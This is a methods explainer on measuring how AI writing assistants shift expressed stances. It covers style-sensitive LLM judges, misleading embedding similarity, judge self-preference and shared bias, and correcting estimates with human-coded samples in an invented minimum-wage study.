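Ratings converged on 22 of the 29 attributes. AI raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs were at the 10th percentile for confidence, and by 2.6 points for those at the 90th. Regression to the mean may explain part of this gap, since a paragraph that one set of readers rates very low will often be rated higher by another. But the standard deviation of perceived confidence also fell, from 24.1 to 20.5. If an instrument responds to confidence as readers do, its error will be largest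 for the most hesitant writers, and subtracting the same amount from every assisted essay won't correct it.

The effects were larger when the model did more of the writing. Across the 20 attributes that readers rated out of 100, the average change was 10.5 points when the model was given only the writer's numerical rating of the proposition and 10.2 when it was given their bullet points. The average change was 6.0 when the model improved a finished paragraph and 4.8 when it rewrote one. The last two conditions are the closest to pure polishing, and they still changed readers' impressions.

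Readers who found a writer more confident also tended to find them more extreme, with a correlation of 0.60. If the two scales had the same spread, a rise of 7.8 in confidence would go with a rise of about 0.60 × 7.8 = 4.7 in extremity, close to the 4.5 the researchers found. Readers may therefore have been inferring extreme opinions from a confident tone. This calculation doesn't prove that they were, because the models may also have made stronger claims.

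Just over half of the writers who preferred the AI paragraph to their own said it reflected their opinion better. But when asked whether they were happy for AI to make their politics seem more extreme, writers gave an average of only 35 out of 100. In a follow-up study, warning writers that AI does this had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI text or preferred it to their own.

Adding a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance didn't reliably reduce the distortion either. AI still made writers seem 6.2 points more extreme, compared with 7.4 without the instruction (p = 0.08). When the researchers generated several drafts and chose the one with the smallest predicted distortion of the writer's stance, the figure fell to 3.4. But writers then preferred the AI paragraph in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%, perhaps because the chosen drafts also made them seem less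 confident and less clear than ordinary AI drafts did. Anyone who wants a model to change only the style of a text should expect to have people check the result.

### Edits that change the meaning

Abdulhai and colleagues argue that AI assistants alter what people say even when asked only to correct it. They used 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. Each student had written a draft and revised it after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to gpt-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from expanding the essay to fixing only its grammar. This let them compare each model's revisions with the students' own.

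The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Models told to make minimal edits cut pronouns by 31–56% and used 40–87% more adjectives. When making general revisions, they used more emotional language, both positive and negative.

Some edits went beyond style. One student concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the disadvantages, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku, which was meant to correct the grammar, wrote that the *drawbacks* didn't outweigh the *benefits*, so America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edit reversed the student's reason, removed "perhaps" and added a condition. A coder would probably still label the passage as against adopting the cars now, even though the argument no longer makes sense.

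Another student raised four objections to the cars before concluding in favour of them. The revision by gpt-5-mini kept that conclusion but reduced the objections to a clause saying the technology is imperfect. As with the café owner's post, the revision changed the balance of the argument without changing the label.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that models frequently changed writers' conclusions, but they support this with examples rather than a count. Models asked to correct only the grammar also received expert comments about claims and evidence, which may have prompted some of the changes. The comments can't be the whole explanation, because the shift in emotional language was even greater without them. The examples show that a "grammar only" request doesn't guarantee a style-only edit, but a team can't use them to estimate how often its assistant would move an essay from *against*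 to *for*.

### Why high similarity doesn't prove that a stance survived

Both research teams used embeddings, the lists of numbers that an encoder produces from a text, and reached opposite conclusions. Sourati and colleagues found high similarity between versions and concluded that the meaning was preserved. Abdulhai and colleagues concluded that the meaning had changed, because the models' revisions moved essays far in a common direction, while the students' own revisions moved them less and in various directions.

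Researchers usually compare two embeddings, **a** and **b**, by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. An embedding can reflect topic, vocabulary and tone as well as stance. If a model made every essay more formal, it could shift all their embeddings in the same direction without changing any of their conclusions, so a shared direction doesn't prove a change in stance.

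High similarity also doesn't prove that stance stayed the same. In *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter* (2022), a widely recommended encoder gave "climate change is real" and "climate change is not real" a similarity of 0.9. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a case in which negation raised the similarity. A long sentence about grants scored 0.96 against a copy that changed "may be available" to "may very well be available", and the score rose to 0.98 when one of the two was also negated.

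A reversal can be harder to detect in a longer text. Suppose an encoder represents a 20-sentence essay as the average of 20 sentence embeddings, all of the same length and unrelated to one another. Replacing one sentence with an unrelated one leaves 19 of the 20 in place, so the similarity is 19/20, or 0.95. If an assistant instead reverses the essay's concluding sentence, and the new sentence has a similarity of 0.9 to the old one, the essay's similarity is (19 + 0.9)/20 = 0.995. Real encoders are more complicated, but the example shows how an essay can switch from *for* to *against* in its last sentence and still easily pass a similarity threshold of 0.95.

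*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers retrained encoders to keep opposing views apart. These encoders are better suited to checking stance than a general-purpose encoder, but they are themselves measures of stance, and people would have to check their errors.

### Measuring style sensitivity

The minimum-wage team can measure its judge's style sensitivity directly, using the 300 unassisted essays that people have already labelled.

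1. Have the assistant polish each essay. Use requests that real users make, such as "fix the grammar" or "make this flow better", and assign them at random.
2. Have coders who haven't seen the originals label the polished versions, mixed in with other essays.
3. Have two other people compare each pair of versions side by side and say whether the position is the same. Keep the pairs that pass both checks.
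4. Score both versions of every essay with the judge, in random order and with the same settings.
5. Subtract the original's score from the polished version's, and average the differences over the pairs that passed.

*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for a different task. The study asked 11 models whether a table or chart from a scientific paper supported a claim, then asked again after a language model had reworded the claim, averaging ten answers each time. Correcting grammar and improving fluency had little effect. A more cautious tone raised the probability of answering "supported" in all 11 models, by 2 to 9 percentage points for claims that the evidence refuted, though accuracy mostly held steady.

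Their study also shows that step 3 is difficult. Four researchers checked 282 of the reworded claims and judged that 81.8% had kept their meaning. The share was 90% when the model inserted a single decorative word, such as "noteworthy", and 74.5% when it tried to make the claim impress reviewers. Kappa between the checkers was only 0.25, partly because "same meaning" was by far the more common answer. They agreed that most claims had kept their meaning, but often disagreed about which ones hadn't. People have more room to disagree about a whole essay, so the team should report its results with and without the disputed pairs.

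Suppose people confirm that 250 of the 300 polished essays kept their position. The judge scores 30 of these one point higher than before polishing and 5 of them one point lower.

| Invented study, human label | Pairs | Scored higher | Scored lower | Style sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 97 | 7 | 2 | +0.05 |
| Neutral | 85 | 17 | 1 | +0.19 |
| Against | 68 | 6 | 2 | +0.06 |
| All | 250 | 30 | 5 | +0.10 |

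The 95% confidence interval for the overall figure is about 0.06 to 0.14, so polishing raises the judge's scores. The effect is largest for neutral essays, which are more common in the assisted group. Weighting the three labels by their shares in that group (40% *for*, 40% neutral, 20% *against*) gives a style sensitivity of about 0.11. The judge's mean error was 0.12 higher for assisted essays than for those written alone, so its response to polishing could explain nearly all the difference.

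That match depends on how closely the test resembles the study. Some of the real assisted essays contain only a few accepted suggestions, while an assistant drafted others from scratch. The team should repeat the test with lighter and heavier editing before attributing the whole error to style.

Some of the 50 essays that failed the check did so because polishing changed their position, which is a real effect of the assistant and belongs in the results. Others failed because coders don't always give the same essay the same label twice. The coders' relabelling test shows roughly how many failures to expect from this inconsistency alone, and scoring some originals twice does the same for the judge.

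To find out which features affect the judge's scores, the team can change one at a time, for example by deleting "I think" or adding "clearly" or "arguably" to an otherwise unchanged sentence. It could also have a human copy editor polish some of the essays. If scores rise after the assistant's edits but not after the copy editor's, general tidiness is not the cause.

*Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* describes a harsher version of the test, which tries to preserve a post's content while rewriting it until a stance classifier changes its label. This can reveal weaknesses in the classifier, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary polishing would cause the same mistake.

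### Changing the stance and keeping the style

A judge that scored every essay 0 would show no sensitivity to style, but it wouldn't detect stance either. The team therefore also needs the reverse test, which changes the position and keeps the style. Someone rewrites polished essays that clearly support the rise so that they oppose it, keeping the same length, tone and structure. Adding "not" to the conclusion isn't enough, since the essay would then argue one thing and conclude another. Once coders have confirmed the new position, the judge scores both versions. A perfect judge would score each original +1 and its rewrite −1, a change of two points.

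The team should run the test in both directions. If the judge's scores shifted by 1.85 points when essays changed from *against* to *for*, but by only 1.50 when they changed from *for* to *against*, the judge would be missing some of the opposition in polished essays. It would then make assisted writers look more favourable to the rise than they are.

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, combined both kinds of rewriting. They reversed the meaning of 239 policy statements from voting advice websites by adding "not" or using an antonym. They also made versions that kept the meaning but changed the grammatical form, such as "What the government should raise is the minimum wage" in place of "The government should raise the minimum wage". Four fairly small open-weight models rated each version on a seven-point scale.

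The models were rating their own agreement with the statements, however, not labelling an author's stance. For the two Gemma models, rewrites that kept the meaning typically moved the answers by 0.5 to 1.2 points, more than random variation between runs could explain. Among pairs where a model clearly took a side on both versions, up to 27% of its answers pointed the wrong way, depending on the model and the type of rewrite. Larger models made fewer such errors. A model whose own answers about the minimum wage are unstable might still judge consistently whether an essay supports a rise, because the essay contains the answer. The study is more useful to the team as a source of rewrites than as an estimate of how the team's judge will behave.

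### When conviction is part of the message

Someone could object that none of this is error. "The minimum wage must rise" is a stronger claim than "I reckon the wage has to go up", and a reader who notices the difference has understood both sentences correctly. Similarly, in the study by Wu and colleagues, a cautious rewrite added "approximately" to a percentage, which makes the claim easier to support. A model that accepts the hedged claim more readily may be correct to do so.

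Two further experiments by Röttger and colleagues give the objection some support. In one, readers received 20p and were told that any part they sent to a paragraph's writer would be tripled, and that the writer might return some. They sent 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In the other, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. The gap was 2.87 points for the paragraphs where AI had most changed readers' impressions, and was not significant for those where it had changed them least. Confidence may be only part of the reason, since the paragraphs with the 2.87-point gap had also changed more in other ways, such as how informative they seemed.

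The objection is right if a study measures how an assistant affects readers, for instance whether it makes the public look more divided than it is. Perceived conviction is then part of the outcome, so readers' ratings are the standard, and a judge told to ignore tone would miss much of the effect. The objection is wrong for the minimum-wage study, because its codebook counts both hesitant and fierce supporters as *for*, and a judge that scores them differently has made a mistake.

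A team that wants to measure both stance and conviction should score conviction separately, with its own definition and its own human ratings. It could then report, for example, that assisted writers supported a proposal slightly more often and sounded much surer about it. A single score for "strength of support" would mix these two findings.

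## When the judge shares the assistant's leanings

A judge may also misread assisted essays because it resembles the assistant. Both are usually large language models trained on much of the same text, and a team might use one company's models for both jobs. If the assistant leans towards a higher minimum wage, the judge may too, which could affect its labels. Using such a judge to measure the assistant's influence is circular, because the judge may share the bias the team is trying to detect.

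A judge that shares the assistant's leanings can leave the measured shift intact, hide it or exaggerate it, depending on how those leanings affect the scores.

### What a shared lean does to the scores

Suppose careful coders could give an essay any score from −1 to +1 instead of choosing between three scores. Every essay written without the assistant scores 0.0, and using the assistant moves essays to +0.2. The judge's own opinion, if someone asked for it, would also score +0.2.

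| Judge | Written alone | Assisted | Measured shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.0 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Measures everything from its own view | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Calls everything within 0.25 of its own view neutral | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reads the assistant's style as support | 0.0 | +0.3 | 0.3 |

A judge that treats its own view as neutral scores every essay 0.2 too low. Assisted essays look neutral and unassisted essays look slanted against the rise, but the difference between them is still 0.2 because the error is the same for both. The team makes a mistake only if it reports the scores themselves rather than the difference, for instance by announcing that the assistant made people's writing more balanced.

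A judge that scores views near its own as neutral gives 0 to anything between −0.05 and +0.45, which covers both groups. A fair judge with an equally wide neutral band around 0 would also miss this shift, but it would detect a shift if the assistant moved people to +0.3. The leaning judge would miss any move in the assistant's direction up to +0.45 but detect a move of just over 0.05 in the opposite direction.

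How much of the assistant's effect this band hides depends on how spread out the essays are. Suppose the unassisted essays are spread evenly from −0.5 to +0.5 and the assistant moves every one of them by 0.2. The leaning judge labels 45% of the unassisted essays *against* and 5% *for*, and it labels 25% of the assisted essays *against* and 25% *for*. The average label rises by 0.40, the same as with the fair judge. The band hides the most when the assistant mainly moves lukewarm writers, who may well be the easiest to move.

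If a judge mistakes the assistant's style for support, it raises the scores of only the assisted essays, here by 0.1. Even a judge with no political lean can show this kind of style sensitivity if it associates the way assistants write with the positions they tend to take.

The team can't tell from the scores alone which kind of judge it has. A measured shift of 0.2 could be a real shift of 0.2 scored by a judge with a constant offset, or a real shift of 0.1 plus 0.1 that the judge added for style. This makes it harder to interpret the rise in neutral essays that Abdulhai and colleagues found when they used gpt-4o to score essays written with gpt-4o-mini.

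### Mistakes that models have in common

Two models that both answer a question correctly may have little else in common, so Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, looked at their mistakes. They gave 18 models from six families 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biology and psychology, and estimated how likely each model was to fail a question of a given difficulty. If models *i* and *j* fail independently, the chance that both fail question *t* is the product of their separate chances, *p*<sub>it</sub>*p*<sub>jt</sub>. The researchers' index measures how far joint failures exceed this:

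$$\text{BEI}_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,(Y_{it}Y_{jt} - p_{it}p_{jt})$$

Here *T* is the number of questions, *Y* is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it succeeds, and *a*<sub>t</sub> is the share of the other models that answer correctly, which gives easy questions more weight. Suppose two models each have a 10% chance of failing each of 1,000 questions, and 90% of the other models answer each question correctly. By chance, the two models should share about 10 failures. If they share 40, the excess is 0.03 per question and the index is 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.027. A second index measures how often two models that both fail choose the same wrong answer, after allowing for some wrong answers being more tempting than others.

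On both indices, models shared mistakes within and between families. For example, GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from three different companies, tended to choose the same wrong answers.

Kuai and colleagues then had three models judge answers to a separate set of questions on law and business. The more mistakes a judge shared with another model, the less reliable its approval of that model's answers was. The correlation was about 0.5 for both indices, and about 0.45 on a set of maths problems. Differences in ability may explain some of this, because weaker models make more mistakes that a judge can share, and a judge's approvals are less reliable when the other model is right less often. For example, a judge that approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones will be correct in 92% of its approvals if the other model is right 80% of the time, but in only 75% if that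 model is right half the time.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found signs that judges and models share a lean on questions with no right answer. Models from 17 developers filled in a questionnaire about their own behaviour. Three LLM judges then rated the models' replies to everyday requests, and 151 people rated a subset of them. On one trait, responsiveness (how well a model adapts to a request and engages with it), the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings.

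No judge rated a model from its own company, so the judges weren't favouring their own developer's models. The judges and the models they rated may instead have had similar leanings about what makes a good assistant. The evidence is thin, because the pattern appeared for only one of the five traits and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.04) even before correcting for testing several traits.

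The same study found that the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. Noise in the human ratings may explain most of this gap. Their reliability was 0.31, so even a perfect relationship with length would produce a correlation of only about √0.31, or 0.56. Dividing 0.44 by 0.56 to correct for this gives 0.79, close to the judges' 0.87. A similar correction raises the human figure for responsiveness only from 0.18 to 0.26, so noise doesn't easily explain the responsiveness gap.

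### Judges that rate their own output

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output more highly than it deserves. To measure it, researchers need a separate way to assess the output's quality, since a strong model may rank its own answers first because they are the best.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had pairs of models answer the same requests, then compared how often a judge chose its own answers with how often a panel of three other models chose them. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of cases, but the panel chose Qwen's answers in 54.5%, so this result does not show self-preference. Some smaller models showed a large bias. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the panel chose them. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human annotators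 on only 74 of 100 comparisons.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges ranked the same answers. Eight recent models answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. Each model placed its own answers closer to the top than the other seven did on average, and the mean gap was 1.22 positions. The gap ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated consultations with patients, the mean gap was about 0.6 positions.

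A judge's scores and rankings can give opposite impressions of whether it favors its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own medical answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. Terra may be a strict scorer that lowers all its scores by the same amount. Its preference for its own answers would then be visible in how it treats different answers, even if comparing its scores with other judges' scores hid it.

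Using a more capable judge may not help. Chen and colleagues found less self-preference in larger models, with a gap of only 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 mostly newer models on pairs of answers of roughly equal quality, and found that more capable models were often no less biased and sometimes more so. The bias fell by 31.5% on average when judges compared answers on separate dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, instead of overall. In the medical study, however, the bias was about the same whether or not judges were asked to score five criteria before ranking the answers.

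Judges may also favour models closely related to them. In the medical study, judges ranked answers from their own company's two models 1.27 positions higher than judges from other companies did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this figure includes judges ranking their own answers, so it doesn't isolate any preference for the company's other model. But the published averages allow a rough estimate. Let *s* be a judge's preference for its own answers and *b* its preference for those of its sibling, both relative to judges from other companies. If the family figure weights the two equally, then

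$$\frac{s + b}{2} = 1.27 \qquad \text{and} \qquad s - \frac{b}{7} = 1.22$$

The second equation includes *b*/7 because the sibling is one of the seven other judges. Solving the equations gives about 1.4 positions for a judge's own answers and 1.2 for its sibling's. If these estimates are right, using gpt-4o to score text written with gpt-4o-mini might be little better than having gpt-4o-mini score its own text.

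### How much of it is really self-preference

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most measured self-preference comes from judges struggling with hard questions. A judge that couldn't answer a question may also fail to recognise the right answer, and will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by guessing. To account for this, they took cases where the judge's answer was worse than a competitor's and replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the competitor's. Any preference for the weaker answer after the swap couldn't be self-preference.

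Across 37,448 comparisons, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared after the swap. On a general knowledge test, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own wrong answers a 46.8% chance of being better than a correct answer, but only 7.3 points of this were specific to its own answers. Some self-preference remained, particularly in larger models, including 23.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B on the same test. Ansari and colleagues' design has no such control, so part of their 1.22 positions may come from models repeating as judges the mistakes they made as writers.

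This criticism does not rule out judge bias in studies of assisted writing. Roytburg and colleagues compared a judge's response to its own answers with its response to other models' answers. If judges favour model-written text in general, both responses rise, and subtracting one from the other removes the effect. But a team that compares assisted essays with essays people wrote alone needs to know about that general preference. A judge with no self-preference could still misread its own text and another model's text in the same direction, and any mistake that the judge shares with the assistant is a problem for a stance study.

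Style probably accounts for some of the remaining bias. When Chen and colleagues had a different model rewrite both competitors' answers in the same style, the bias of the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style altogether by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then rated the selections. Each model's choices were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify the model about half the time, compared with 10% by chance. But self-preference in the overall ratings disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and dropped two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

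The label "your own selection" raised a judge's ratings of a selection by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with a label that credited another language model, whether or not the label was true. The effect was smaller for research proposals, at about 0.2 points out of ten for the overall score, and the label "your own" lowered ratings of feasibility. In the medical study, by contrast, revealing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.09 positions. Names may affect judges differently from phrases like "your own". Hiding authorship from the judge probably won't be enough to eliminate bias, because most of the bias in the medical study was present when the names were hidden.

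### From quality ratings to stance labels

Nearly all of this evidence concerns how models rate the quality or correctness of other models' output. None of these seven studies had a judge label the stance of text that people wrote with an assistant. A judge that ranks its own medical advice too highly may still correctly label whether an essay supports a higher minimum wage, because labeling stance with a codebook leaves less room for taste. But a shared political lean could affect stance labels even if judges showed no self-preference.

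The minimum-wage team can test for this directly. Suppose it collects a second set of assisted essays, written with an assistant from company B, and scores both sets with a judge from each company. The table shows how much higher each judge's mean error is for the assisted essays than for those written alone.

| Invented study | Written with A's assistant | Written with B's assistant |
|---|---|---|
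| Judge from company A | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Judge from company B | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The average false shift is 0.115 when the judge and assistant come from the same company and 0.075 when they come from different companies. Matching the judge to the assistant adds 0.04, but most of the error remains when the companies differ.

The team could estimate the 0.04 without human coding. Both judges score the same essays, so subtracting judge B's scores from judge A's removes the essays' true positions. Compared with essays written alone, this difference is 0.05 higher on A's essays and 0.03 lower on B's. The gap between these figures is 0.08, or 0.04 per judge. Only human coding would reveal the larger error of 0.075, because both judges make it and subtraction removes it too.

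### Judges from other companies, and panels

A team should never score essays with the model that helped write them or a closely related one. Following this rule takes almost no extra effort. In the example above, scoring A's essays with B's judge would reduce the false shift from 0.12 to 0.07. With a real shift of 0.08, the team would still report 0.15.

Judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kuai and colleagues found shared errors across companies, and Contreras found a possible shared lean even though no judge rated its own company's models. Companies may train on similar data or use text from one another's models. Chen and colleagues found that training two different models on the same dataset reduced self-preference in both. The training may have made the models fairer, or it may have led each to favor the other's answers as much as its own, which would make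 them poor checks on each other.

Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several families, but the benefit depends on how independent the judges' mistakes are. Suppose three judges each mislabel 10% of essays and the team takes the majority label. If their mistakes are independent, the majority label will be wrong on about 3% of essays. If all three make the same mistake on 6% of essays and err independently on the rest, it will be wrong on about 6.5%. The panel removes most of the independent mistakes, many of which would have offset one another in the group averages anyway, but keeps the shared ones, which are more likely to create a false shift.

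For the same reason, agreement between similar judges is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose two judges each choose the correct one of three labels 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and they agree on an essay, their label is correct 99.4% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree, and their label is correct only 90% of the time, the same as with one judge.

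Disagreement between judges is more useful than agreement because it alerts the team to an error. If one judge's estimate of the shift is 0.20 and another's is 0.05, at least one is wrong. The team should therefore report each judge's estimate separately as well as the panel's.

The team can use the 600 human-labelled essays to check how independent its judges are. If two judges each mislabel 60 essays and their mistakes are independent, both would be wrong on about 6. If both are wrong on 40, the second judge is a poor check on the first. Some overlap will come from essays that are hard for anyone to label, so the team should also count shared mistakes on essays where the human coders agreed easily, much as Kuai and colleagues gave more weight to easy questions.

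Giving less weight to judges that share mistakes may improve accuracy very little. Kuai and colleagues tried this with three judges checking answers to exam questions. A majority vote was right 84.7% of the time. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised this to 88.1%, and also reducing the weight of judges that shared mistakes raised it only to 88.2%. All three judges were language models, so they may not have been independent enough for the second adjustment to help much. An encoder trained on human labels would probably add more to the minimum-wage panel than a fourth language model, even if the encoder were somewhat less accurate.

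### Mirrored texts and human anchors

The team can measure a judge's lean with mirrored texts, which are pairs that make equally strong cases for opposite sides. For example:

> A gradual rise would help workers more than it would hurt small firms.
>
> A gradual rise would hurt small firms more than it would help workers.

Suppose human coders place the two texts in each pair at +0.6 and −0.6. A fair judge's scores for the two texts should then average 0, and any other average is the judge's lean. To find out where the lean comes from, the team needs pairs in both plain and assistant-like prose.

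| Judge | Scores in plain prose | Lean | Scores in assistant-like prose | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures everything from its own view | +0.4, −0.8 | −0.2 | +0.4, −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Reads the assistant's style as support | +0.6, −0.6 | 0.0 | +0.7, −0.5 | +0.1 |

Only a difference in lean between the two styles creates a false shift, of about the same size.

These pairs wouldn't expose a judge that labels views close to its own as neutral, because both texts are too far from the middle. The team also needs pairs of lukewarm texts, at about +0.2 and −0.2. A judge with the neutral band described earlier would label the lukewarm supporter neutral and the lukewarm opponent *against*.

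Some arguments have no natural opposite. "Nobody who works full time should go hungry" is one example. Even when both sides can be argued, as with a minimum wage, the best case for each may rest on different points. If a model writes the pairs of opposing texts, it may also make a weaker case for the side it leans against, so people should write the pairs or at least check them. Human coders should then label both texts without seeing them as a pair. If the coders find one side more convincing or more extreme, the pair isn't a fair test of the judge.

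Human anchor texts are a simpler check. The team asks people to write short passages ranging from firm opposition to firm support, including several lukewarm ones, and coders agree on where each belongs on the scale. The team then mixes the passages in with the essays. If the judge scores mildly supportive passages at 0 and balanced ones below 0, its midpoint is shifted toward support.

The team can also put a few anchors in the prompt as examples, in matched pairs so that the examples don't favor one side. This might correct a misplaced midpoint or an overly wide neutral band. If every anchor sounds like a person writing alone, the examples are less likely to stop the judge from treating style as support, so some should be in assistant-like prose, with labels from people. Anchors used in the prompt can no longer be used to test the judge, so the team should keep others back for that.

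Mirrored texts and anchors are passages chosen or written to test the judge. They can reveal that it leans, but not how much the lean affects 4,000 real essays, which have their own mix of firm, lukewarm and muddled opinions. To estimate that, the team needs the random human-coded sample, which it can also use to correct the measured shift.

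## Correcting the estimate with a human-coded sample

The 600 essays that coders labelled to check the judge can also correct its estimate. The judge scores all 4,000 essays, and coders label a random sample from each group. For the sampled essays, the team calculates the average difference between the scores (human score minus judge score) and adds it to the judge's average. On average, this gives the same result as having coders label all the essays, with much less labelling.

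Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, using predictions from any machine-learning model. Their guarantee holds however inaccurate the model is, but only if the team chooses the judge's prompt without using the coded essays. If the team picked the prompt that best matched those 600 labels, the judge would probably make fewer mistakes on them than on the other 3,400, and the correction would be too small.

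### The estimator and its variance

Suppose one group has *N* essays with judge scores *f*, and people give *n* of them human scores *y*. The corrected mean is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - f_j)$$

In the coded sample, the judge's mean error was −0.02 for essays written alone and +0.10 for assisted essays, so the corrections are +0.02 and −0.10.

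| Invented study | Written alone | Assisted | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's mean, all essays | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Mean of human minus judge, coded essays | +0.02 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Corrected mean | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The corrected shift is exactly right only because the coded essays have the same mix of errors as the full collection. A real sample would be off by some amount. If the coded essays come from a separate draw, the variance of the corrected mean is

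$$\frac{\text{var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{var}(y - f)}{n}$$

The judge can score thousands of essays for little money, so var(*f*)/*N* is usually small. The interval's width then depends mainly on the number of human-coded essays and how much the difference between the human and judge scores varies from essay to essay.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that, for yes/no labels, the gap variance equals the judge's error rate minus the square of its mean error. The same formula applies to the minimum-wage essays because every mistake is one point in size. It gives 0.10 − 0.02², or about 0.10, for the essays written alone, and 0.10 − 0.10² = 0.09 for the assisted ones. A judge whose errors mostly go in one direction is therefore no harder to correct than an equally accurate judge whose errors balance out.

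The correction also moves the estimates from different prompts towards the same value. With the invented prompt that counted balanced essays as *for*, the judge's means were 0.20 and 0.44, a shift of 0.24. The coders would label those essays neutral, so the corrections would average −0.08 and −0.24, and the corrected means would again be 0.12 and 0.20. A bad prompt still makes the interval wider.

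### How many essays to code

The judge's scores have a variance of about 0.6 in each group. Without a correction, the standard error of the shift is √(0.6/2,000 + 0.6/2,000), or about 0.024, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.25. This narrow interval excludes the real shift of 0.08.

With 100 coded essays per group, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6}{2{,}000} + \frac{0.6}{2{,}000} + \frac{0.10}{100} + \frac{0.09}{100}} = 0.05$$

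The interval is now about −0.02 to 0.18, which includes the real shift but also zero. The table compares corrected intervals with those from human labels alone, assuming each estimate is exactly 0.08.

| Coded essays per group | Human labels only | Judge plus correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.14 to 0.30 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| 300 | −0.04 to 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.15 |
| 400 | −0.03 to 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
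| All 2,000 | 0.03 to 0.13 | not needed |

The judge is still worth using, even though it created most of the apparent shift. Combining its scores with 100 human-coded essays per group gives an interval as narrow as about 480 coded essays per group would give without the judge.

Estimates from real studies would vary around 0.08, so an interval that just excludes zero in the table would often include it in practice. If the real shift is 0.08, the corrected interval would exclude zero in about 36% of studies with 100 coded essays per group and 68% of studies with 400. Coding every essay would raise the share only to about 90%, because the number of writers is limited. Past a few hundred coded essays per group, recruiting more writers may help more than coding more essays.

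These figures are calculated as if the coded essays were separate from the 2,000 in each group, but the team picks them from those 2,000. Accounting for the overlap makes little difference when the coded sample is small. With 100 coded essays per group, it lowers the standard error from 0.050 to 0.049.

With a very poor judge, the correction can make the estimate noisier than human labels alone. If the judge labelled essays at random, the gap variance would be about 1.2, twice the variance of the human scores, and with 100 coded essays per group the corrected interval would be about 1.4 times as wide as the human-only one. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

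$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{y}_{\text{coded}} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{\text{all}} - \bar{f}_{\text{coded}})$$

Setting λ to 1 gives the estimator above, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge's scores. The procedure chooses λ from the data to make the interval as narrow as possible, so λ will be near 0 if the judge's scores are useless.

### Why people must code both groups

Suppose the team codes only essays that people wrote alone, perhaps because it already has labels for them. It finds a correction of +0.02 and applies it to both groups, which gives means of 0.12 and 0.32. The shift is still 0.20, because equal corrections cancel in the difference, as equal errors do. The team would believe it had corrected the judge's errors but would report the same wrong interval as before.

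Coding both groups but averaging all the gaps into one correction fails too. The pooled correction of −0.04 changes the means to 0.06 and 0.26, which leaves the shift at 0.20.

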